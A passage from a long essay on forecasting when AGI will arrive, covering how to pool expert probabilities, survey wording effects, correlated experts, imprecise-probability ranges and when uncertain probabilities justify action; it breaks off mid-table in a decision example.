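A wide spread of estimates doesn't imply late AGI here either. The equally weighted average of the ten-year chances given by Kokotajlo (76%), Ord (45%) and Erdil (37%) is 53%. Ord's list includes no firm sceptic, though. Adding Tsvi, at 5%, lowers the average to 41%, and adding the essay that puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at under 0.1% would lower it further. For the average to fall to 5%, the list would need 71 people with Ben's estimate for every one with Kokotajlo's.

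### Ways to average

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. The simplest method is to average them. If one expert gives AGI a 60% chance by some date and another gives it 5%, the average is 32.5%.

Some forecasters prefer to average on the scale of odds, by multiplying the odds together and taking the root:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60}{0.40}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}} \approx 0.28$$

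Odds of 0.28 to 1 are a probability of about 22%. The mix of experts matters at least as much as the method:

| Experts | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 60%, one at 5% | 32.5% | 22% | 32.5% |
| Three at 60%, one at 5% | 46% | 39% | 60% |
| One at 60%, three at 5% | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| One at 60%, one at 0.1% | 30% | 4% | 30% |

The last row has the largest gap. An average hardly changes whether a sceptic says 5% or 0.1%. The geometric mean changes much more, so a single sceptic at 0.1% can pull an expert at 60% down to a confident late forecast. An enthusiast at 99.9% can pull the result just as strongly the other way. Whether this is desirable depends on whether people with extreme views about AGI usually know something. In weather forecasting they often do, but nobody has a track record on AGI that would show whether the same is true there.

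The geometric mean of the odds does handle new evidence better. Suppose both experts learn something that raises the odds of AGI by a factor of 3. They move from 60% and 5% to 82% and 14%, which average 48%. But averaging their original forecasts first gives 32.5%, and applying the same factor to that gives 59%. With the geometric mean, the answer is 46% in either order.

The geometric mean has its own fault, which is that the result can depend on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose the first expert splits her remaining 40% into 39% for a later date and 1% for never, while the second splits his remaining 95% into 45% and 50%. If we take the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes and rescale so that they add up to 100%, AGI by the date gets 26% instead of 22%, even though neither expert has changed their mind. Averaging the probabilities gives 32.5% both times.

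Both methods also assume that the experts have much the same evidence. Suppose two people start with a probability of one in eight, and each then makes a separate discovery that triples the odds. Both now say 30%, and so does either pooled estimate. But someone who knew about both discoveries would multiply the odds by 9 and say 56%. Similarly, if two sceptics have independent reasons for doubt, someone who knew both reasons could give a lower probability than either of them. To pool well, we need to know why the experts believe what they do, and we can't learn that from the probabilities they enter on a survey form.

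These problems shrink when the experts' estimates are closer together. If Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of superintelligence before 2029 and Erdil gives 15%, averaging the probabilities gives 32.5% and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 30%. Both agreed that the difference between them wasn't huge.

### What AI researchers answer

A larger sample might seem to avoid the problem of picking experts by hand. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports on surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and the October 2023 survey had 2,778, the most of any such survey up to then.

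Researchers asked some survey respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption.

| Question | Respondents in 2023 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
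|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 2023 medians for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. But an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be little or no later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the need for economic deployment, but respondents were told to ignore adoption, so this can't explain the answers of those who followed the instruction.

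Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the first question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the second question, respondents had to estimate automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This exercise may make it easy for people to think their own job is unusually hard to automate. Someone who has just pictured the job hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has pictured a long list of tasks, much as students changed their weather forecasts when a question made them think of all seven days.

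The wording makes a large difference to forecasts for the next ten years. The researchers' combined probability by 2036 was about 30% with the first wording and just under 10% with the second. Raising the lower figure to the higher one would take new evidence about AI with a Bayes factor of nearly 4.

A second change of wording had a smaller effect. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which AI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reaching a milestone. They asked the other half how likely AI was to reach it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. The published date of 2047 combines the two, so it depends partly on how many people got each form.

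Surveying more experts doesn't resolve their disagreement. With 1,714 answers, Grace and colleagues could estimate the average opinion quite precisely, and the margin of error was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. As they point out, it narrowed because they had asked more people, and the respondents were no closer to agreeing.

Experts' forecasts do seem to respond partly to events. In these surveys, the expected wait for machines that can do every task was 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The last drop came in the period that included the release of ChatGPT, so the researchers were reacting to something, even if the dates they gave depended on how they were asked. These changes don't fit the common complaint, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeats with a warning about the limited data, that experts put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever anyone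 asks. If they did, their answer would have a Bayes factor of 1 and we could ignore it.

### Newer panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of that name as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. In the round of April and May 2026, the institute asked for the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave 80%. It then asked in what year this would happen, if it did. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the median of 2050 that the institute reports is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100.

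Multiplying these figures gives about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though this is a rough estimate because the medians come from different people. It puts the chance within ten years at perhaps 15%, well below the 25% from treating 2050 as an ordinary median. Panellists may also be slow to agree that AGI has arrived, because the definition is strict. AI has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

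As of February 2026, the Metaculus forecast, based on nearly 2,000 responses, put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the site's definition of AGI as too strict in some ways and too loose in others. The definition requires general robotic abilities, which lag behind the rest of AI, but doesn't require AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

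| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | A four-part test that includes robotics | 2033 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2047 |
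| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

All but one of these medians fall within a 20-year span, and the exception is the one that changes most with the wording. Most of the forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic, so some medians may be earlier now.

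### Who counts as an expert

AI researchers know the technology but aren't practised forecasters. Only 7.6% of those in the 2023 survey said they had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people. The people who have thought about it most are self-selected, because someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to spend years forecasting it. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey made very accurate predictions for 2025, and Epoch describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional. Nine in ten respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

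The average of published forecasts can be misleading if some experts are more likely to publish than others. Imagine 100 equally competent people, of whom 20 give AGI a 60% chance within ten years and 80 give it 5%. Their average is 16%. If the first group is five times as likely to publish a forecast, the published forecasts will average about 36%. That is more than double the average for the whole group, but the increase comes entirely from who publishes and is not evidence about AI.

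Selection can also skew surveys toward long timelines. People who are convinced that AGI is close may be too busy building it to respond, or may work for companies that discourage them from talking. Grace and colleagues got replies from 15% of the people they contacted in 2023. They paid respondents and revealed little about the survey's subject in advance, and when they checked for bias, they found none large enough to change the results much.

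Choosing experts by their forecasting record is appealing but hard. Subject experts predicted recent AI progress better than superforecasters did, and company leaders predicted it better than most, although they gain from making AI sound imminent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more sceptical about AGI than the experts were. By spring 2026, the institute's work showed the superforecasters' median forecast to be three years earlier than the experts', and they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Anyone who justified a late forecast in 2022 by citing superforecasters would now have to abandon the forecast or find another reason for it.

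Pooling forecasts can also hide a correct minority view. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw AI's recent results in mathematics, which the median researcher had not expected until about 2054. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". This is only one case, and far more lone predictions have failed than succeeded. But a mixture of the individual forecasts would at least have kept some probability on Schmidt's view, whereas taking the median discarded it.

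### Experts who read the same report

Ten experts who have each studied AI separately give us much more than ten who have read the same report. If the errors of $n$ people have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their forecasts removes only as much error as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts would. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,714 researchers who answered the question about every task are worth about ten independent people. Six close colleagues with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2.

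In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their minds, and they name METR's report as the largest single reason. They take it to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4% chance. Others changed their forecasts in the same weeks. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, all of these forecasts are too early for the same reason, and an observer who counted them as separate confirmations would be badly misled.

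Mowshowitz thinks the change is in the right direction but some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that the report shouldn't have surprised anyone who had listened to what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their progress. On that view, much of the apparent new agreement comes from people catching up with old evidence.

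Forecasters also react to one another. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) describes people's timelines getting longer during 2025 and shorter again in 2026, and its writer treats other people's updates as a reason to update too. This is sensible if they know something he doesn't. But if Kokotajlo updates because of a METR report, the writer updates because Kokotajlo did, and a third person updates because both of them did, the same report has been counted three times. To prevent this, forecasters can publish the probability they would hold before deferring to anyone and let readers combine the estimates.

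Forecasts of late AGI can also share a source. Many rely on the seventy years of AI research that have not produced AGI, or on steady economic growth, so ten sceptics who cite the same record provide little more evidence than one.

### Plausible and probable

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to AGI safety uses disagreement more cautiously than Ord does. It infers from the wide range of published forecasts that many timelines are plausible, including ones in which very capable AI arrives by 2030, but it gives no probability for any of these timelines.

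The inference is hard to fault, partly because its conclusion is modest. If competent people who have studied a question put real weight on an answer, it would be rash to rule it out without a strong argument. But "plausible" could mean 30% or 2%, so Ben can agree that AGI by 2036 is plausible and keep his 4% estimate. The inference applies equally to late dates, since competent people also put real weight on 2060.

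To get a number, a reader has to decide how likely each forecaster is to be the one worth following, and weight the forecasts accordingly. If she gives Kokotajlo's 76% a weight of one in ten, her weighted average for AGI within ten years is at least 7.6%, even if every other forecaster says zero. A weight of one in twenty guarantees only 3.8%. So whether expert disagreement rules out a confident late forecast depends on whether she gives Kokotajlo a weight above about 7%, and she can't work out that weight from the spread of published forecasts.

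This hardly matters for Google DeepMind's purpose. Google DeepMind uses the claim to argue for safety measures that developers could put in place at short notice, and that argument requires only that nobody can exclude an early date. Ord needs more, because a forecast can cover a wide range of dates and still give AGI only a 4% chance of arriving in the next ten years. His estimate of roughly 45% comes from how much he trusts the people who expect AGI soon and from his own reading of the evidence.

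## Using a range of probabilities instead of one

A reader who can't decide how much weight Kokotajlo's forecast deserves could keep all four forecasts instead of averaging them. Kokotajlo gives a 76% chance of AGI within ten years, Ord 45%, Erdil 37% and Tsvi 5%, so she would say that the chance is between 5% and 76%. This range is an imprecise probability. By using it, she seems to avoid having to defend any one number, so she might also avoid having to decide whether late forecasts need as much evidence as early ones.

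Her belief is now a set of probability distributions, and its range for an event runs from the lowest probability in the set to the highest. She judges one event more likely than another only if it has a higher probability in every distribution. A die has an 83% chance of showing five or less, and every distribution gives AGI within ten years a lower chance than that, so she thinks the die roll is more likely. But she doesn't think AGI within ten years is more likely than heads on a fair coin, less likely, or equally likely, because the comparison comes out differently in different distributions.

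Having no view on which of two events is more likely is different from thinking they are equally likely. If she thought AGI and heads were equally likely, bending the coin to land heads 52% of the time would make her think heads was more likely. If her range for AGI is 5% to 76%, she still has no view after the coin is bent. She can compare events whose ranges overlap if the forecasters all rank them the same way. For example, if all four think AGI by 2046 is more likely than AGI by 2036, so does she.

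When evidence comes in, she updates each probability in her range by Bayes' rule. Evidence that favours AGI within ten years by a factor of 3 would raise her 5% to 14% and her 76% to 90%.

The forum post *Imprecise Probability I* treats the ends of a range as prices. If a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2036, someone whose probability ranges from 5% to 76% would buy it for up to $5, sell it for $76 or more, and not trade at prices in between. The post also suggests an explanation for a survey result. Grace and colleagues found that people give earlier forecasts when asked for the year by which AI has, say, a 50% chance of reaching a milestone than when asked for the chance that it does so by a given year. Perhaps the first wording makes people report the earliest distribution in their range, and the second makes them report the latest. The post offers this only as a possibility, and the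 explanation needs a reason why each wording would bring out that end of the range, since the reverse would predict the opposite pattern.

### Two coins

Suppose a forecaster has one coin that she knows is fair and another that could be biased to any degree in either direction. If she has to give a single probability of heads, she will probably say 50% for both. If she can give a range, she can say 50% for the first coin and, for example, 10% to 90% for the second.

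A wide distribution doesn't have this effect. Anna is unsure when AGI will arrive, and her forecast covered 90 years, but she is sure which probabilities to use. She gave AGI within ten years a chance of exactly 33%, much as the forecaster gives exactly 50% to the fair coin.

Joseph Halpern contrasted two such coins when he reviewed Davidson's report before its publication. He called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, though he wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. The version he read put the probability of AGI by 2036 between 1% and 17%, with a central estimate of about 7%. Halpern objected to the goal of producing a single estimate, but he thought this one was probably as reasonable as any other.

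Davidson started with many probability distributions, one for each choice of inputs, and then took their weighted average. Halpern complained that the average doesn't show how unsure Davidson was. Halpern would have kept all the distributions and assigned a degree of confidence to each. Davidson agreed that averaging was a substantial choice that suits only some ways of making decisions. He had wanted to start with the simplest version of the analysis.

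A single distribution does distinguish between the coins in how the forecaster would respond to evidence. After ten heads in a row, she would still give the fair coin a 50% chance of heads, but Laplace's rule would raise the other coin's chance to 92%. Her initial 50% for each coin doesn't show this difference. Davidson's readers are in a similar position if they see only his 8%. They lose less if they also see his low and high estimates, although Halpern noticed that Davidson never said how confident he was in that range.

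Halpern also worried about considerations that nobody had thought of. Davidson seemed to have found more factors the longer he worked, and Halpern guessed that ten smart people would find still more. Halpern's own examples were a government hostile to AI research and a country that attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI first. Both would delay AGI. But accounting for growth in research and computing power had raised Davidson's central estimate, so an overlooked factor could also favour an earlier date. Unknown factors are therefore a reason to extend the range in both directions. Davidson later observed that Halpern was criticising the use of a single measure, not whether the estimate was too high or too low.

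### An exchange about *AI 2027*

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made a similar complaint in a 2025 exchange with defenders of the *AI 2027* forecast. He argued that an intuition is only as reliable as the process that produces it, and that forecasters get very little feedback on their intuitions about AGI. Well-informed people also keep disagreeing about it for an unusually long time. He therefore doubted that anyone could estimate the quantities in a timelines model very precisely. Even a forecaster with a wide distribution can be too precise in this sense. Her 80% interval might span 90 years, but she is still too precise if she insists that the median is 2042 and has no reason to prefer it to 2047.

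He imagined a modeller who has no better reason to set the median for some quantity at 40 than at 50. He thought she should keep 40, 50 and everything in between. He wouldn't apply this to every pair of numbers. If the choice was between 2030 and 2060 as the median date for AGI, he thought AI was progressing fast enough to make 2060 unreasonable. He trusted that intuition only because it drew on a lot of timelines research and on projections that seemed conservative. Someone new to the subject, with just a feeling that 2060 was too far off, would not have had enough justification to rule it out.

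One participant replied that DiGiovanni's argument wasn't specific to AI, so it was an argument against giving probabilities for unprecedented events in general. The participant said forecasters had done fairly well with increasingly unprecedented events, but conceded that AI might be the most unprecedented event anyone had tried to predict. DiGiovanni answered that beliefs about such events should still be probabilistic, with a range that widens gradually as the events become less familiar. The participant responded that a range of probabilities isn't a probability, just as a range of numbers isn't a number, and that DiGiovanni wouldn't even state a median.

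A reply from the *AI 2027* side conceded more, accepting that nobody can estimate these quantities with high precision and that much of the disagreement will last. It argued that the work was still valuable because it gave people a new framework for thinking about timelines and laid out the reasoning behind the forecasters' beliefs. DiGiovanni appreciated the openness, but he thought that if those beliefs ought to be imprecise, publishing an imprecise forecast would be even more open.

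A forecaster can rule out a lot with a range of medians instead of a single one. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, a median of 2035 gives it a 54% chance within ten years, and a median of 2050 gives it 25%. A forecaster who refuses to choose between the two has rejected both confident short timelines and confident long ones. Even the median of 2060 that DiGiovanni found unreasonable would give AGI an 18% chance. But these chances also depend on the shape of each distribution. Ben's median was 2042, and he gave the next ten years only 4%. If the forecaster allows distributions as narrow as his, her range runs from 4% to 54%.

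Forecasters' record on AI gives DiGiovanni some support. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had earned their reputation with precise forecasts about geopolitics, yet they considered AI's gold-medal result at the Olympiad very unlikely. This suggests that precision in one field may not carry over to another, though one bad miss doesn't prove that they should have used ranges.

### A bag of marbles

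The statistician Peter Walley (1996) worked out how to learn from past observations when one starts with almost no information. In his example, someone draws six marbles from a bag, which are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the problem is to estimate how likely the next one is to be red.

The answer from Laplace's rule depends on how the possible colours are listed. If the list is "red" and "not red", the chance of red is 2/8, or 25%. If the list is red, blue and green, it is 2/9, or 22%, and with ten colours it is 2/16, or 12.5%. Someone drawing from the bag doesn't know how many colours it contains, so Walley required an answer that doesn't depend on the list.

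Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains how the method meets this requirement. It takes all the priors in a standard family that have the same strength $s$, and updates each by Bayes' rule. If $a$ of the $n$ marbles so far are red, the probability that the next one is red lies between

$$\frac{a}{n+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a+s}{n+s}$$

The strength, $s$, works like a number of imaginary draws added to the record. We get the bottom of the range by counting none of them as red, and the top by counting them all as red. With a strength of 1, the range for red is 1/7 to 2/7, or 14% to 29%, however many colours are on the list. The range is 0 to 100% before the first draw, and its width halves after $s$ real draws.

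Bernard suggests a strength of 1 or 2. If the strength were close to zero, one red marble would raise the probability that every marble was red to almost 1, while if it were enormous, drawing marbles would hardly change the range of probabilities. A strength of at least 1 also makes the range wide enough to include the answers that standard frequentist methods give.

For AGI, each year since 1956 is a draw, and all 70 have been failures. With a strength of 1, the chance of AGI next year lies between 0 and 1/71. Over the next ten years, the member at the top of the range gives a chance of failure of

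$$\frac{70}{71}\times\frac{71}{72}\times\cdots\times\frac{79}{80} = \frac{70}{80}$$

The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore between 0 and 12.5%. If the forecaster counts months, there are 840 past failures and 120 draws to come, so the top of the range is $1 - 840/960$, which is again 12.5%. Before anyone had tried to build AGI, the range would have been 0 to 100% with either unit, whereas the starting figure from Laplace's rule depended on the unit.

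With a strength of 2, the top of the range rises to about 23%. These numbers match the formula $(C_1/C_2)^a$, whose exponent $a$ the lack of a typical time scale does not determine. A set with strength $s$ covers almost exactly the exponents from 0 to $s$, so the forecaster no longer has to defend a single exponent, though she still has to defend the largest one.

She still has to decide what counts as effort. The next table again assumes that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year.

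| What counts as effort | Range with strength 1 | Range with strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0 to 12.5% | 0 to 23% |
| Researcher-years | 0 to 65% | 0 to 88% |

The model doesn't require a choice between years and months, because both measure calendar time. Choosing between calendar time and research effort changes the top of the range much more than doubling the strength does. A forecaster who can't choose could include both, which gives her a range of 0 to 65%.

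The model also works poorly on records that contain no successes. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) applies the model to engineering systems in which several parts can fail from a shared cause, and found that a strength of 2 "learns too fast from the data" where a kind of failure had never occurred. The same thing happens with AGI. One member starts with a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's central figure. With a strength of 1, seventy failed trials lower its yearly chance to 1 in 21,300, even though someone who expected a 1 in 300 chance should have predicted those seventy failures. In Davidson's own model, the prior with that starting point has a strength of 300, so the failed trials barely change it.

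The engineering paper recommends that forecasters set limits on the prior and allow a range of strengths, with larger strengths when there are no successes. Davidson's model does something similar. With first-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100, it puts the probability of AGI within ten years between 0.9% and 5.6%. This range is much narrower than 0 to 12.5%, but to get it the forecaster has to say how hard AGI looked in 1956, which she hoped to avoid.

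### What a confident forecast needs from a range

A forecaster who uses a range of probabilities can make a confident late forecast only if her whole range for AGI within ten years is at or below about 5%, and a confident early forecast only if it is at or above about 95%. Davidson's published range for AGI by 2036 was 1% to 18%. A forecaster who held that range for the next ten years could make neither forecast, because she couldn't choose one end and ignore the other.

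The next table shows how much evidence it would take to move from various ranges to each kind of confident forecast, assuming all members agree on how strong the evidence is. The top of the range determines how much evidence a late forecast needs, and the bottom determines how much an early one needs.

| Starting range | To bring it all down to 5% | To bring it all up to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 171 against | 171 for |
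| 5% to 76% (the four forecasters) | 60 against | 361 for |
| 1% to 18% (Davidson) | 4.2 against | 1,881 for |
| 0 to 12.5% (strength 1, calendar years) | 2.7 against | No amount is enough |

Using a range makes it harder to be confident in either early or late dates. Starting from Davidson's central estimate of 8% alone, a late forecaster would need a factor of only 1.7, and an early one a factor of about 220. With a range, the two requirements are equal if the range is balanced around even odds. If it leans towards late dates, early forecasts still need more evidence, as they do with a low single prior.

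### Ranges that can't learn

The last row of the table shows a problem that philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose someone knows so little about a coin that she rules out no probability distribution over its flips, and the coin then lands heads ten times. One of these distributions assigns 100% to ten heads followed by a tail, and another assigns 100% to eleven heads. The ten flips fit both perfectly, so they can't count against either, and her probability of heads on the next flip still ranges from 0 to 100%.

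*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains how Walley's model avoids this. At the start, the model allows any probability for the next outcome, but not every belief about the underlying chances, because its priors all belong to one family and have the same strength. With a strength of 1, the probability of heads after ten heads in a row is between 91% and 100%. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) calls this starting state near-ignorance, because an entirely ignorant person couldn't learn.

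Near-ignorance solves only half of the problem for AGI. The bottom of the range, $a/(n+s)$, stays at zero until the first success, which would be AGI itself. Other evidence can't raise it either, because multiplying odds of zero by any factor gives zero. If recent progress in AI favoured AGI within ten years by a factor of 100, the top of the range would rise from 12.5% to 93%, but the bottom would stay at zero.

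So if a forecaster adopts this set to assume as little as possible, she can never confidently forecast that AGI will come early, no matter what AI achieves short of AGI. Yet she needs only modest evidence to confidently forecast that it will come late. If she instead allows every distribution, she treats early and late forecasts alike, but only because she can never make either one confidently.

The natural reply is that she should leave out distributions that assign probabilities near 0 or 100% without good reason. DiGiovanni holds that principles such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, justify ranges narrower than 0 to 100% even before there is much evidence. This seems right, but she then has to say where the range starts. If it starts at 1%, raising the bottom to 50% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 99, and if it starts at 0.01%, the evidence has to multiply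 them by 9,999. The dispute about how low a prior should be then becomes a dispute about the bottom of the range.

### Evidence that widens a range

Evidence can also make a range wider. This can be harmless, as when evidence triples the odds for every probability in a range of 1% to 18% and the range becomes about 3% to 40%. The evidence still has the same direction and strength for every probability in the range. Dilation is stranger, because the range becomes wider whatever the evidence turns out to be.

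Roger White, the philosopher who defended the principle of indifference, uses dilation to argue against imprecise probabilities. In his example, you have no idea whether a claim is true, so your range for it is 0 to 100%. A friend who knows whether it is true paints over both sides of a fair coin. She writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. You toss the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

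Before the toss, your probability for heads was exactly 50%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your range for heads becomes 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up. White finds it absurd that looking at a fair coin could destroy your knowledge of its chances, especially when you knew in advance that it would. Someone who had given the claim a single probability of 50% would have stayed at 50% for heads.

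*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) gives a general version. An agent knows the exact probability of an event but has no idea how the event is related to something she is about to observe. Whatever she observes, her range of probabilities for the event widens to 0–100%, so she could be better off not looking.

Dilation could also affect an AGI forecast. Ben's probability for AGI within ten years is 4%. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a leading AI company will announce next month that it is replacing its main training method. He doesn't know whether the announcement would make AGI within ten years more likely, because the company might have found a better method, or less likely, because the old one might have stalled. In one member of his set, the announcement has an 80% chance if AGI is within ten years, and in another it has a 20% chance.

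| | First member | Second member | Ben's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| If the company makes the announcement | 6.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% to 6.4% |
| If it doesn't | 1.6% | 6.4% | 1.6% to 6.4% |

Ben has a confident late forecast today and knows he won't have one next month, whatever the company does. A critic could call this absurd, since Ben hasn't learned anything that favours early AGI. If he had averaged the two members, he would have stayed at 4% and treated the announcement as irrelevant.

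But Ben thinks the announcement matters a good deal and doesn't know in which direction, and the wider range expresses that better than an unchanged 4% does. In White's case too, you have learned that heads now depends on a claim you know nothing about. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) says of a similar case with two coins that the original belief seems too precise, the later one seems too imprecise, or both. Ben's original 4% was plausibly too precise if ordinary industry news can leave him unsure whether he is above 5%.

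That paper's remedy is to add beliefs about which members to trust, and then beliefs about those beliefs. It argues, partly from a conjecture, that dilation effectively disappears at the highest level. Another remedy is to change how the set updates. In an example in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), Dempster's rule leaves the range the same whatever one observes. But the choice of rule comes with an assumption about how the missing information came to be missing, so a forecaster can't pick a rule just because she likes the result.

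### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga, who proposed the equal-weight view of disagreement, argues that credences should be sharp, meaning single numbers. His argument uses two bets, which someone offers one straight after the other. They could be about AGI, with these amounts:

| | AGI by 2036 | No AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Lose $90 | Win $15 |
| Second bet | Win $95 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

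Nobody who knows that both bets are coming should refuse both, because taking both wins $5 for certain. Anyone with a single probability will take at least one, because the first bet looks good if that probability is below 14.3% and the second looks good if it is above 9.5%.

A forecaster with a range of 1% to 18% might refuse both bets. The first has an expected loss of about $4 if the probability is 18%, and the second has an expected loss of about $9 if it is 1%, so neither is clearly worth taking.

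She could promise herself to take the second bet if she refuses the first. Elga answers that by the time she considers the second bet, the first is no longer available. Her beliefs about AGI and the amounts she could win or lose have not changed. If she would be free to refuse the second bet on its own, it is hard to see why she must accept it after refusing the first. DiGiovanni argues that people with imprecise beliefs can avoid such losses without acting against their own preferences. That depends on how they make decisions, which is a separate question from what they should believe.

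If Elga's argument succeeds, an AGI forecaster needs a single probability, but the argument doesn't help her choose one. She could replace her range with 2%, which is a confident late forecast, or with 15%, which isn't. She would need to justify that choice with the same evidence and assumptions about priors as anyone else.

### Where the edges come from

The ends of a range can seem as arbitrary as a single number. DiGiovanni discusses someone who is 45% to 65% confident that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and asks why the range shouldn't be 42% to 66%. He admits that the ends are vague and no exact pair of numbers describes such a belief perfectly. He still thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number, because it doesn't favour one way of weighing the evidence over another without a reason.

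A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay doubted that using a range removes the problem, since people must still decide how well justified a distribution has to be before they include it. DiGiovanni replied that every theory of rational belief has fuzzy standards, and that this doesn't oblige anyone to be completely precise. His reply works as a defence of ranges in general, but it doesn't help when a conclusion depends on exactly where the range begins or ends.

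One might try to escape by taking the middle of the range. The result then depends on what one takes the middle of, much as the cube factory's answer depended on whether people measured length or volume. Davidson's range of first-trial probabilities, from 1/1000 to 1/100, shows this:

| What the forecaster takes the middle of | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| The number $N$, from 100 to 1,000 | 1.6% |
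| The final chance, from 0.9% to 5.6% | 3.3% |
| The first-trial probability, from 1/1000 to 1/100 | 3.8% |

All three results are confident late forecasts, but the range they come from is not, because it extends to 5.6%. Taking the middle discards, without any evidence against them, the higher probabilities that kept the forecast from being confident. This is a small example of Halpern's objection to averaging.

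A forecaster can't call her range cautious simply because it is wide, either. DiGiovanni says he doesn't treat broad imprecision as "a privileged default", and that how imprecise a credence should be depends on the hypothesis. He opposes precision beyond what the evidence and plausible basic principles support. By that standard, a forecaster should be able to say what makes each extreme distribution in her range credible, whether it makes AGI almost impossible this century or almost certain by 2030.

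Exactly where a range ends matters most when it ends near a threshold. With first-trial probabilities up to 1/100, Davidson's model gives AGI a chance of up to 5.6% within ten years, just above the 5% limit for a confident late forecast. If the highest first-trial probability were 1/121, the chance would be at most 5%. Davidson thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more about the first-trial probability, so nobody can justify insisting on 1/121 and ruling out 1/100.

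## When a small or uncertain probability is enough to act on

A minister deciding whether to fund AI safety research needs to know whether the chance of AGI within ten years is high enough to justify the cost. That depends on how much the research would cost and achieve, as well as on the evidence about AI. The difference between a 5% and a 5.6% chance may not matter to her. Acting as if a forecast might be true can require much less evidence than believing it.

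Arguments about timelines often confuse how probable AGI is with whether that probability is high enough to act on. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, complains that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell whether they are confident that the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. A sceptic who answered him, while disputing whether the probability was below 1%, asked for more evidence before anyone used experts' opinions as a basis for funding. That sets a standard for spending money but doesn't show that the probability is low. Conversely, when someone says governments should prepare for the possibility of AGI by 2030, listeners sometimes think she is predicting that it will arrive by then.

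### Davidson's example

Halpern's main complaint about Davidson's report was that it didn't connect its probabilities to any decision. In his reply, Davidson made up a choice about whether to invest in AI safety research, with these payoffs:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

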